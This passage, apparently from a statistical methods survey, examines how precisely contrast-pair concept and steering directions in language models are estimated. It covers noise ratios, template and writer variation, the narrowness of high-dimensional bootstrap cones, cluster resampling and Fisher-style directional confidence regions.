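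A small pilot can identify the difficult concepts. Across concepts, the accuracy of eight-story detectors correlated with the agreement between the 250-pair directions (rank correlation 0.77 to 0.82). Smaller pilots were noisier, and larger ones were less informative because almost every detector was close to perfect.

### When the reference contains the sample

To measure convergence, Braun took 500 contrast pairs from each of 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour of AI assistants, recorded activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and computed a reference direction from all 500. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of these pairs, 25 times for each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets,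 and used 250 in the main experiments.

These cosines are higher than two separate samples would give, because every pair in the subset also contributes to the reference. The effect is easiest to see if the pairs contain no signal at all. Suppose that each pair difference is pure noise with total variance T, that the subset contains n pairs and that the reference contains N. A pair in both averages has a weight of 1/n in one and 1/N in the other, so it adds T/(nN) to their dot product. The n shared pairs together add T/N, while different pairs add nothing on average. The lengths of the two averages are about √(T/n) and √(T/N), so the cosine is

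(T/N) / √(T²/(nN)) = √(n/N)

With 100 pairs out of 500, pure noise gives a cosine of 0.45. With 150 pairs, it gives 0.55.

When there is a signal, the same steps give

cos(subset, reference) ≈ √((1 + τ²/N) / (1 + τ²/n))

A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs therefore implies a τ² of about 31, which would give a cosine of 0.76 between two independent sets of 100 pairs. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.86 between independent sets. The overlap matters less when estimating how close the subset's direction is to its limit, because a reference from 500 pairs is itself fairly accurate. For that comparison, the 0.9 should be about 0.87.

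Braun's data provide another estimate of τ². The average pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long in those where it worked worst. Squaring these ratios and correcting for the 500-pair sample gives a τ² of about 3 for the best datasets and above 15 for the worst. Values of 3 and 15 would give subset cosines of 0.99 and 0.95 at 100 pairs, consistent with the convergence curves. Braun also found that the more steerable datasets generally converged faster, as expected from their lower noise ratios.

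The overlap also affects the earlier figure from Braun and colleagues, who reported that directions from 200 to 500 examples of one prompt format agree at above 0.99. Each dataset has only 1,000 examples, so two random draws of 500 share at least 250 on average. At a τ² of 15, two separate sets of 200 pairs would agree at about 0.93. Sampling error at these sizes is still small, but some remains in the least steerable datasets.

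Directions converged fastest when Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left out the answer letter at the end. With these prompts, directions from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most datasets, which implies a τ² of about 1 or less. But Braun wrote the instructions for each dataset, so the contrast between an encouraging and a discouraging instruction recurs from pair to pair. Ten pairs may be enough to find the direction of that contrast but too few to find the one that more varied instructions would give.

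### Variation between templates

Repeated instructions leave the same kind of error as the templates in the earlier example of 100 pairs from ten templates. In general, if n pairs come in equal numbers from K templates, and differences between templates account for a share ρ of the total variance, the variance of the mean is

tr(Σ)·(ρ/K + (1 − ρ)/n)

Independent pairs would give tr(Σ) divided by their number. The sample is therefore worth 1/(ρ/K + (1 − ρ)/n) independent pairs. For 200 pairs, this gives:

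| Templates | 2% of variance between templates | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112 | 41 | 10 |
| 20 | 169 | 105 | 36 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Adding pairs from the same templates reduces only the (1 − ρ)/n term of the variance, where n is the number of pairs and ρ is the share of variance that comes from differences between templates. With five templates and ρ = 10%, the estimate can't be more precise than one from 50 independent pairs, however many pairs are added.

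Comparing directions from random halves of the pairs can miss a large error. Suppose τ² is 10, half the variance is between templates, and the 200 pairs come from five templates. Directions from two random halves would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. If another researcher wrote 200 pairs from five new templates, the two researchers' directions would have a cosine similarity of only 0.49, and each would be about 45 degrees from the limit.

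Contrast pairs are often built from a few templates. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) computed directions for 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they used five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, each with the same 20 questions, which gives 100 pairs. If the choice of prompt accounts for a tenth of the variance, the 100 pairs give about as much precision as 34 independent pairs. If it accounts for half, they give about as much as 10. Reusing the questions reduces these numbers further.

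### Changing who wrote the stories

Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time, computed a direction from the remaining stories, and compared it with a direction computed from the omitted group. The median cosine between the two directions was about 0.95 for languages, 0.92 for genres and 0.87 for the two story-writing models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sampling error explains little of the difference between the two models' directions, because directions computed from two sets of 500 matched pairs from the mixed collection had a cosine of at least 0.994.

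If we treat the two writers as a random sample of possible writers, a cosine of 0.87 implies that the variance between writers is about 0.15 times the squared length of the true mean. That is about 5% of the total variance, but averaging over two writers only halves it. The direction from all 1,000 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.96 with the direction for an unlimited variety of writers, an angle of about 15 degrees. A researcher who compared only random halves of the pairs would estimate the angle at about 3 degrees. About 37 pairs, each from a different writer, would give a direction as accurate as the one from these 1,000 pairs.

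Two writers are too few to measure the variance between writers precisely, although taking the median over 1,036 concepts helps. A human writer might also differ from both models more than the models differ from each other. By the same calculation, languages and genres each add about 0.015 to the squared relative error, compared with about 0.075 for writers, because there are more languages and genres than writers to average over.

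None of this hurt classification within the collection. Directions from one writer's stories ranked the other writer's stories correctly with a median probability of 0.993 to 0.998, so a researcher who only wanted a detector would have had no reason to look for a second writer.

### Splitting by topic

A researcher can include group effects in a split-half comparison by keeping all of a group's pairs in the same half. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) did this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they used 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They used ten topics to choose the layer and repeatedly split the other fifteen into sets of seven and eight, so that each half had about 30 pairs and no topic appeared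 in both.

Across four models, directions estimated from separate halves of the 60 pairs had an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. With the split-half correction, the estimated cosine between a direction from all 60 pairs and the direction that unlimited pairs would give is about 0.92 to 0.96 in English, but only 0.43 to 0.76 (41 to 65 degrees) in Yoruba. Sentiment classifiers still performed above chance in every case. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, for example, the Yoruba directions had an average cosine of 0.10, but a classifier at the same layer correctly labelled 62.5% of messages on unseen topics.

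The individual agreement values depend heavily on the topics. When Said and colleagues changed which fifteen topics they used for evaluation, the Yoruba agreement in the same Gemma model ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. The order of the languages was more stable, with English first and Yoruba last in all 77 comparisons that had a result for every language. The reason for this order is unclear. The models' tokenizers split Yoruba words into more pieces than English ones, but the languages also differ in structure and in how much training text the models had in each. Three native authors per language wrote about separate topics, so differences between authors may explain part of the variation between topics.

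Said and colleagues found that mean differences were more reproducible than the weights of logistic classifiers in all 23 settings where they could compare them. However, high agreement did not guarantee that a direction represented sentiment. When they averaged activations over all tokens in one early layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the Yoruba directions from the two halves agreed at 0.94. But the direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. They therefore excluded layers where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more.

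### Changing the prompt or the task

Changing the prompt format can change a direction much more than changing the writer does. Braun and colleagues found cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 between the directions they measured with seven different formats.

The position of the recorded token had the largest effect. In four formats, the text ended with the answer letter, and Braun's team read the activation there. In the other three, they read it just before the model would answer. Directions from the formats that shared the answer letter and added instructions, worked examples or both agreed at 0.61 to 0.86. Directions from the three formats without the letter agreed at only 0.32 to 0.44. Braun attributes the gap between the two groups to the different computations required to choose an answer and to continue after one.

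But all seven formats steered about equally well on average, and datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy with the others. The formats agreed less on individual questions. In the thesis, Braun found that some formats' effects on the same questions were negatively correlated, although their dataset averages were similar. Similar average steering is therefore poor evidence that two directions are the same.

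The directions changed even more in a study of reasoning by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of metadata, a hint about the grading code or an unethical insider tip. To compute a direction, they took the mean activation of responses whose written reasoning mentioned the cue and subtracted the mean of those whose reasoning did not. If the direction represents a general tendency to disclose influences, it should change little when the cue changes.

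In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the professor, metadata and insider cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the direction for the grading cue had slightly negative cosines with all three. The professor cue gave similar directions on two question sets, GPQA and MMLU (cosine 0.78), but the direction from a third, BBH, had cosines of 0.15 and 0.04 with them. In the two smaller models, the directions for different cues did not consistently agree, and one pair of directions in Gemma 3 4B had a cosine of −0.84.

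Differences between layers complicate these comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer separately for each cue and question set, ranging from layer 3 to layer 41 in Gemma 3 12B. The directions that disagreed with the others mostly came from very early layers. In another comparison, they built directions from template responses and used one layer per model. The mean cosine between cues was 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. Some of that agreement may come from the wording of the templates, which makes the responses more alike than real ones.

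Sampling error could also cause the disagreement. The responses in each comparison were unmatched, and for the professor cue in Gemma 3 12B, 171 mentioned the cue and 112 did not. On GPQA, linear classifiers ranked the two kinds of response correctly with a probability of only 0.61 to 0.70, so the noise ratio may be very high. If τ² were 200, directions from two samples of this size would agree at only about 0.40, even for the same cue. A split-half comparison within each cue would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Noise could produce the −0.84 only if it were concentrated in a few dimensions.

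As in Braun's experiments, the effects of steering varied less than the directions did. Nguyen's team also optimised vectors to make the model likely to produce chosen responses. For the professor cue on GPQA, these vectors were nearly orthogonal to the mean-based directions, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. Yet on MMLU, where steering worked best, the share of Gemma 3 12B's responses that mentioned the cue rose by 24 to 28 percentage points with every method.

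### Data size and steering strength

Bas and Novak tested how the number of examples affects steering in Llama 3.1 8B. They added each vector at strengths from 1 to 10 and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly the responses showed the trait. In the results they present, which are for a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased. They concluded that about ten examples are enough to capture the direction, and that 100 or more reduce the noise and allow stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent.

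Vectors from small samples tend to be longer because they contain more noise. If τ² is 10, a vector from ten pairs contains as much noise as signal, while in one from 100 pairs the noise is about a third as long as the signal. Raising the steering strength scales signal and noise equally, so the vector from ten pairs disturbs the model much more for the same push towards the concept. Bas and Novak observed that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, as one would expect if the noise was averaging out.

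Bas and Novak found no relation between the size of this difference and steering quality across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). Vector length also predicted little in Bhattarai and Alhanai's two Llama models, probably because it doesn't reflect the scatter.

Successful steering does not show that ten examples capture the direction. Because the noise averages to zero, a mean difference from ten pairs has, on average, the same component along the true mean difference μ as one from 1,000 pairs. The ten-pair estimate can therefore push the model just as far towards the concept while pointing 45 degrees away from μ.

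## Bootstrap confidence regions for a direction

Researchers with hundreds of pairs can compare directions estimated from separate samples. With only ten pairs, they usually use the bootstrap instead, which imitates new samples by redrawing pairs from the one they have. It produces a cone around the estimated direction that should contain the true direction 95% of the time. The cone has about the right width when there are enough pairs, but with few pairs and many dimensions it is too narrow and can miss the true direction almost every time.

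### The algorithm

The researcher starts with n pair differences and their mean, v, and then takes these steps:

1. Draw n pair differences at random from the original n, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average them to get a redrawn direction, v*.
3. Record the angle between v* and v.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times and find the 95th percentile of the angles.

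The confidence region consists of all directions within that angle of v. The computation is cheap because it reuses the recorded activations.

Beran (2025), in *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres*, constructs the same kind of cone for unit vectors, such as the directions in which birds fly off after release. Beran proves that the probability that the cone contains the true mean direction (its coverage) approaches the chosen level as the number of observations grows. The theorem assumes that the true mean is not zero, since a zero vector has no direction, and that the number of dimensions stays fixed as the sample grows. Concept directions are estimated in a very different setting, with perhaps ten pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

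### Why the cone is too narrow

Set the length of the true mean μ to 1 and write x for τ²/n, where τ² is the noise ratio. By the earlier formulas, v then has a squared length of about 1 + x, and its cosine with the true direction is

cos(v, μ) ≈ 1/√(1 + x)

A redrawn direction is v* = v + δ, where δ is the change due to redrawing. The scatter of the pair differences around v determines the size of δ, and its expected squared length is x(n − 1)/n, or about x. In high dimension, all the pair differences have nearly the same dot product with v, so replacing some of them with copies of others hardly changes v·v*. This makes δ nearly perpendicular to v. The squared length of v* is therefore about 1 + 2x, and

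cos(v*, v) ≈ √((1 + x)/(1 + 2x))

At x = 1, as in the ten-pair sycophancy study with τ² = 10, a redrawn direction has a cosine of about 0.82 with the estimate (35 degrees), whereas the true direction has a cosine of 0.71 (45 degrees). The noise has about the same length in both cases, but the bootstrap adds it to v, which is longer than μ because it already contains noise. The same noise rotates a longer vector by a smaller angle.

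The 95th percentile is somewhat wider than the typical angle, because some redraws contain more repeats than others. With ten pairs, the squared length of δ at that percentile is about 1.6x. With 100 pairs, it is about 1.23x. If τ² is 10 and the noise spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions, the results are:

| Pairs | Half-angle of the 95% cone | Angle between the estimate and the true direction |
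|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46° | 55° |
| 10 | 42° | 45° |
| 20 | 35° | 35° |
| 100 | 18.5° | 17.5° |
| 1,000 | 5.9° | 5.7° |

The ten-pair cone is only three degrees too narrow, but it almost never contains the true direction. With equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions, the angle between the estimate and the true direction hardly varies from sample to sample and would usually be within about a degree of 45°. For the same reason, the 100-pair cone would almost always contain the true direction, rather than 95% of the time. If the noise occupies only a few dimensions, the angle varies more and the coverage is less extreme.

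How far the cone misses the true direction matters more than how often it covers it. With 100 pairs and a τ² of 30, the cone usually misses, but by too little to matter in practice. Its half-angle is 28.1 degrees, and the true direction is 28.7 degrees from its axis. When x is small, both cosines are approximately 1 − x/2, so the bootstrap gives nearly the right angle. At x = 0.1, the cosines are 0.957 and 0.953.

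The bootstrap is most misleading when the pairs contain no signal. As x grows without limit, the cosine between a redraw and the estimate falls only to 1/√2, so researchers should expect a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71 from noise alone. Ten pairs of pure noise would give a 95% cone with a half-angle of about 52 degrees, and 1,000 pairs would give one of about 46 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, such a cone looks like strong evidence for a direction.

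Comparing redraws with each other has a similar problem, since two redraws of pure noise have a cosine of about 0.5. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a comparison of this kind in Neural FOXP2, a method for making a model answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They redraw sentences with matched meanings, recompute the main directions of difference between English and the target language, and measure the average squared cosine between the results. They interpret values near 1 as evidence that the directions are reproducible. For a mean direction, pure noise would give a value of about 0.25. They use singular vectors (the principal components of the uncentred differences), for which the noise value could be different, so they would need to measure it.

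### What statisticians have proved

Theoretical results on the bootstrap in high dimensions depend on the quantity being estimated. Pouzo (2014), in *Bootstrap Consistency for Quadratic Forms of Sample Averages with Increasing Dimension*, proves that a version of the bootstrap reproduces the distribution of the squared length of an average of noise vectors if the number of dimensions grows more slowly than the fourth root of the sample size. As a rough guide, meeting this condition with 4,096 dimensions would require more than 4,096⁴ pairs, or about 280 trillion. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the bootstrap may also work with smaller samples. A better guarantee for the length of the noise wouldn't correct the cone, because the redrawn noise already has about the right length and the error comes from the extra length of v.

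Some quantities are much easier to bootstrap. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proves that a bootstrap with random weights works for the largest entry of a sum of vectors, even when the dimensions far outnumber the observations. A researcher could use this to put valid intervals around all 4,096 entries of a concept direction at once. But the intervals would extend about 4.4 standard errors either way, so together they would allow an error vector more than four times as long as the typical one. They could identify individual entries that differ from zero, but would constrain the angle between the estimated and true directions only loosely.

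The bootstrap can also make the opposite error. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested it on linear regression, seeking only a valid interval for a single coefficient. When they redrew the residuals, their 95% intervals missed the true value 10 to 15% of the time with 0.3 predictors per observation, and about 20% of the time with 0.5. When they redrew whole observations, which is the closest equivalent of redrawing contrast pairs, the intervals were too wide to be informative.

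A plain average is simpler than a regression. If a researcher chooses a direction u in advance, perhaps from an earlier study, v·u is an average of n numbers, so the usual bootstrap theory applies. This reasoning does not cover the angle between v and μ, because v comes from the same data as the redraws.

Directions from classifiers and principal components have their own problems. Classifiers often include a penalty that shrinks their weights towards zero. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, studied penalised regression with 200 observations and found that bootstrap coverage fell further below its target as they raised the number of predictors from 20 to 200. They attribute this to extra bias from the bootstrap. The mean has a similar problem, because noise raises its squared length from 1 to 1 + x in the estimate, and redrawing the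 sample raises it again to 1 + 2x.

In *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) simulated 1,000 observations and bootstrapped the largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the first principal component. When no direction had much more variance than the others, the bootstrap overestimated the eigenvalue's sampling variance fourfold with 100 dimensions and up to 60-fold with 500. The bootstrap became reliable only when the largest eigenvalue was far above the others, which made the problem nearly low-dimensional.

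### Correcting the angle

The simplest remedy for a mean direction uses M, the average dot product between distinct pair differences, as the estimate of ‖μ‖². The estimated cosine between v and the true direction is then

cos(v, μ) ≈ √M / ‖v‖

This correction is the same as estimating τ² and substituting it into 1/√(1 + τ²/n). In the ten-pair example, M is about 1 and ‖v‖² is about 2, which gives 0.71 without resampling.

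The correction is only as reliable as M. With ten pairs and a τ² of 10, M has a standard error of about 4% in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, so the angle ranges from 44 to 46 degrees within two standard errors of M. If the effective dimension is 50, the standard error is at least 21%, and the range widens to at least 40 to 53 degrees.

The ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable for estimating the error of M because a redrawn sample contains copies of the same pair, and the dot product of a pair difference with its own copy includes all of its noise. Averaged over redraws, the bootstrap value of M is exactly ‖v‖², so redrawing restores the bias that M removes. A better method is to recompute M n times, leaving out a different pair each time, and multiply the standard deviation of the n results by √(n − 1). This tends to overstate the error when noise dominates, which is safer than understating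 it.

Splitting the pairs into halves also avoids the problem, because no pair contributes to both directions. But the result of a single split depends on which pairs fall in each half. Averaging over many splits removes that variation but adds no new data. Over all possible splits, the dot product between the two half-sample directions averages exactly M, so split halves and the correction formula rely on the same evidence.

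Another remedy is pivoting, which rescales the error so that its distribution depends less on unknown quantities. *Improved pivotal methods for constructing confidence regions with directional data* develops versions for unit vectors that seem to give more accurate coverage in practice. But pivoting a vector usually requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer pairs than dimensions. More elaborate bootstraps are not a dependable substitute either, since El Karoui and Purdom found that bias-corrected intervals performed erratically in high-dimensional regression.

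None of these methods can detect a flaw that all the pairs share, such as the sycophantic answer always being option A. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) looks for directions that correspond to chemical properties in a model of molecules. It reports that the median cosine between the bootstrap directions and the original was close to 1 for nearly every property, but warns that this stability does not rule out confounding.

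### Intervals for accuracy and steering effects

Often the researcher only needs to know how well the direction classifies or steers, not its angle. Each of these results is a single number, so it is easier to put an interval around, but rebuilding the direction from redrawn pairs still causes a bias. The cosine between a redrawn direction and the true one is about 1/√(1 + 2x), the same as for a direction estimated from half as many pairs.

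The directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from eight stories per side have a τ² of about 10.6. If the noise is spread equally over 35 dimensions, the classification formula gives a probability of 0.88 of ranking two new stories correctly with the original directions, and about 0.83 with the redrawn ones. A bootstrap interval for classification performance would therefore be centred too low. The spread of the redrawn results can still be informative, but their average should not replace the result for the original direction.

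Test examples must also be kept out of the data used to estimate the direction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part* (Gangloff, 2026), a study of mathematical concepts, scores each text on its own concept with a vector rebuilt without that text, so that the text's dot product with itself does not inflate the score. A bootstrap sample may contain several copies of an example, so leaving out one copy is not enough. The researcher should set aside the test examples first and resample only from the rest.

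The variance of a score can level off above zero as the number of examples grows. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau tested a nonlinear version of concept vectors and fitted the variance of the resulting score, which is a share between 0 and 1. In one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, the fitted variance was 0.235/N + 0.0368, where N is the number of examples per set. The constant term alone corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19.

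### Redrawing prompts and redrawing pairs

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation in the data that the researcher resamples. If the researcher builds one steering vector, tests it on 200 prompts and resamples the prompts, the interval shows how the effect of that vector might change with other prompts. It omits the error from building the vector.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) report bootstrap intervals in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They built vectors for three components of empathic replies: expressing emotion, interpreting the other person's situation and asking exploratory questions. Each vector was the mean activation of 100 replies that showed the component minus the mean of 100 that did not. They added the vectors to Llama 3.1 8B as it replied to 200 posts from people seeking support, and a classifier scored each component from 0 to 2. They computed the intervals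 by resampling the 200 posts 10,000 times, keeping each vector fixed. All 18 intervals, one for each combination of component, steering direction and random seed, excluded zero.

Each of the three seeds used new examples to build the vectors, so the differences between seeds give some evidence about construction error. Adding the interpretation vector raised the interpretation score by 0.32, 0.43 and 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.08. In a separate control experiment, the interval for the same effect was 0.14 to 0.44, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 from the choice of posts alone. The seeds therefore show no clear sign of additional error from building the vector. But with only three values, the true standard deviation could be half as large or six times as large.

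In the control experiment, which used other examples, the vector for expressing emotion raised its score by only 0.03, compared with 0.08 to 0.105 in the main runs, and the interval of −0.04 to 0.10 included zero. The interval for one vector can therefore exclude zero even if the interval for another vector made by the same method includes it.

Angles between the vectors are harder to interpret, because Ha and colleagues did not bootstrap the examples behind them. When they balanced the examples for the other two components, the cosine between the emotion and interpretation vectors weakened from −0.395 to −0.124. Without intervals that include construction error, we can't tell how much of this change came from balancing and how much from drawing new examples.

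*CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from learned features inside a model, redraws the contrasting examples using two seeds. The resulting vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. The toxicity vectors reduced the measured behaviour by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of 0.011. If that is the usual sample standard deviation, a 95% interval for the mean reduction extends about 0.10 either way, because it rests on only two values. Both sets of examples came from the same fixed pool, so any examples they shared would have raised the cosine.

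### Dependent examples

The bootstrap assumes that the redrawn items are independent. The 200 pairs in the earlier example are not, because they share five templates. The estimate from those pairs is about 45 degrees from the direction that unlimited templates would give, but the 95% cone would have a half-angle of only about 11 degrees, because redrawing pairs keeps nearly the same mix of templates every time.

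The remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole templates together with all their pairs. In this example, it widens the cone to about 42 degrees. The cone is still too narrow, because the cluster bootstrap does not correct the bias from the length of v. For the corrected angle, the researcher should compute M only from dot products between pairs with different templates. Five templates are also very few, and no resampling method can show how much a sixth might differ.

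Gangloff's study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Gangloff tested whether vectors for mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, reflect which structures are special cases of others. One test used 520 pairs, each with a structure and a more general one. If the vectors reflect this relation, texts about the special case should score relatively higher on the general structure's vector than texts about the general structure score on the special case's vector. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this held for 56% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

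If the 520 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 60%, and Gangloff could have concluded that the vectors reflect the relation. But the pairs involve only 97 structures, and all the pairs that include groups depend on the same texts about groups. Gangloff therefore used a cluster bootstrap, resampling the structures and recomputing the result from all the pairs among them. The interval widened to 47% to 65%, which includes chance. An interval this wide implies that the 520 pairs carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. In three of the four models, the result would have been significant if the pairs had been treated as independent, but it is not significant under the cluster bootstrap.

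Redrawing structures also captures some of the error in the vectors, since that error varies from one structure to another. But it does not correct any bias that noisy vectors introduce into the scores. Gangloff would need separate sets of texts for each structure to correct that bias.

### A short recipe

1. Choose the unit of redrawing. If pairs share a template, topic or writer, use that group as the unit.
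2. Compute v from all the pairs and M from dot products between pairs in different units. Leave out one unit at a time to estimate the error of M. If M is not clearly above zero, do not report a confidence cone.
3. Otherwise, report √M/‖v‖ as the estimated cosine with the true direction, along with its range.
4. Use the ordinary bootstrap cone only if this cosine is above about 0.95, and redraw whole units.
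5. For classification or steering, set aside the test examples first. Rebuild the direction from several separate sets of units, redraw the test examples for each direction, and report both sources of variation.

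## Confidence regions from directional statistics

The bootstrap builds a confidence cone by resampling pairs. An older method scales every pair difference to unit length, then computes the cone from a formula. Geologists have used it since the 1950s for directions in three dimensions. With ten pairs in 4,096 dimensions, noise makes its standard estimates overstate how closely the differences agree in direction, but a simple correction removes most of the error.

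### Fisher's problem

Lava becomes magnetised along the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. In the early 1950s, the geologists Jan Hospers and Keith Runcorn measured these directions in Icelandic lava flows and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how to analyse them. Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, explains why ordinary averages can fail for angles. For example, the average of 1° and 359° is 180°, although both angles point close to 0°. Gauss's theory of errors avoided this problem because astronomers' errors were tiny, but the lava directions were widely scattered.

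Fisher's solution, published in 1953, treats each direction as a vector of length 1. For contrast pairs, this means dividing each pair difference by its length:

uᵢ = dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

Let ū be the average of these n unit vectors. Its length, R̄ = ‖ū‖, is the mean resultant length, and its direction, m̂ = ū/R̄, is the mean direction. R̄ is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. For the pair differences (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2) from the earlier example, R̄ is about 0.91.

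To get a confidence region, Fisher also needed a model of the scatter. The von Mises–Fisher distribution, which extends Fisher's model to any number of dimensions, has the density

f(u) = C·exp(κ m·u)

where m is the true mean direction and C is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The concentration κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around m. At κ = 0, every direction is equally likely. As *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) explains, m̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of m in any number of dimensions, provided that the vectors do not cancel exactly.

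### Fisher's cone

In three dimensions, Fisher's 95% cone around m̂ has a half-angle α given by

cos α = 1 − ((n − R)/R)·(20^(1/(n−1)) − 1)

where R = nR̄ and 20 is 1/0.05. Palaeomagnetists call this angle α95, and Deenen (2011) describes Fisher's paper as a milestone in their field.

One of Fisher's datasets contains nine directions from an Icelandic lava flow of 1947–48. Mardia's estimate of κ, 39.5, implies that R̄ is 0.975 and R is 8.77. The two factors in the formula are 0.23/8.77 = 0.026 and 20^(1/8) − 1 = 0.454, so cos α is 0.988 and the cone's half-angle is 8.8 degrees.

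Fisher also tested whether 45 much older lavas were magnetised in the opposite direction to today's field. Their mean direction was 3.9 degrees from the exact reverse, and κ was only 7.5. The formula gives a half-angle of 8.4 degrees, so the data are compatible with a complete reversal.

The large-sample cone in d dimensions follows from the spread of the unit vectors. Let A be the length of their true mean, which R̄ estimates. Fischer, Gaunt and Swan (2024), in *Stein's Method of Moments on the Sphere*, derive the covariance of the von Mises–Fisher distribution, in which each of the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to m has variance A/κ. Averaging n vectors divides this by n. The squared length of the perpendicular error is therefore A/(nκ) times a chi-square variable with d − 1 degrees of freedom, while the average has length A along m. Dividing the first by A² gives

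tan²α ≈ χ²/(nκA)

where χ² is the 95th percentile of that chi-square distribution. *Inference for spherical location under high concentration* (2019) proves that caps based on this chi-square distribution also work when the directions cluster very tightly.

For the nine lavas, the large-sample formula gives 7.5 degrees instead of 8.8, because it treats the estimated κ as exact. The usual small-sample estimate of κ is (n − 1)/(n − R), or 35, and a formula in Revets (2010), *Stress Orientation Confidence Intervals from Focal Mechanism Inversion*, gives a 95% interval for κ of about 15 to 63.

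The concentration that a given κ implies depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a κ of 39.5 gives an average cosine of 0.97 with the mean direction. In 4,096 dimensions, it gives about 0.01, which is nearly indistinguishable from chance.

To relate κ to the noise ratio, suppose the noise is equal in all dimensions. A single pair difference then has a cosine of about A = 1/√(1 + τ²) with the true direction, and κ is approximately dA/(1 − A²). Substituting these into the cone formula gives tan²α ≈ (τ²/n)·(χ²/d). Because χ²/d is close to 1 in high dimension, this is the earlier formula for the error angle with a small margin added. With ten pairs and τ² = 10, κ is about 1,360 and the cone has a half-angle of 45.5 degrees, so it just includes a true direction 45 degrees away. The cone therefore works in high dimension if the researcher knows κ.

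### Testing for a preferred direction

Before drawing a cone, a researcher should check whether the unit vectors have any preferred direction. The Rayleigh test does this with the statistic ndR̄², which follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom if all directions are equally likely and n is large. For the nine lavas, the statistic is 25.7, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for three dimensions.

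The high-dimensional version subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation:

Z = (ndR̄² − d)/√(2d)

*On high-dimensional sign tests* (Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2013) proves that Z approaches a standard normal distribution as n and d grow, however fast d grows relative to n. Most high-dimensional results restrict that rate. In the paper's simulations, the normal threshold led to slightly too many rejections, and the chi-square threshold was more accurate.

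With ten pairs, τ² = 10 and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, Z would be about 37, so the test would detect the signal easily. If τ² were 250, the test would still detect a signal about half the time, even though the estimated direction would typically be 79 degrees from the true one.

*Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2015) proves that, among tests that treat all directions alike, the Rayleigh test is the most powerful against weak von Mises–Fisher signals. A researcher who already has a candidate direction can get much more power by testing only whether the new pairs point that way. In the same ten-pair example, such a test would detect a signal half the time even at a τ² of about 15,000. The candidate must come from other data, because reusing the pairs that produced it would bias the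 test in its favour.

The Rayleigh test cannot detect an axis along which vectors point both ways equally often, however strong the pattern is. *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (2025) notes this limitation and recommends the Bingham test, which uses squared cosines and so doesn't depend on their signs. The answer letters in the sycophancy example could produce this pattern. If A is the sycophantic answer in half the pairs, the difference between A and B appears in every pair difference but cancels in the average. The Rayleigh test would not detect this difference, and it shouldn't, because the difference isn't part of the mean direction.

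Noise that is unequal across dimensions causes false positives. If the noise has an effective dimension of 50 but the researcher uses d = 4,096, Z varies about nine times as much as the test assumes. Ten pairs of pure noise would then give a significant result about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Paindaveine and Verdebout suggest rescaling each dimension to make the noise more even, but leave the effect on their tests to future work. Alternatively, the researcher can randomly swap the positive and negative texts within each pair and recompute R̄. Swapping preserves the unequal noise, and ten pairs allow 512 distinct values of R̄.

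### Fewer pairs than dimensions

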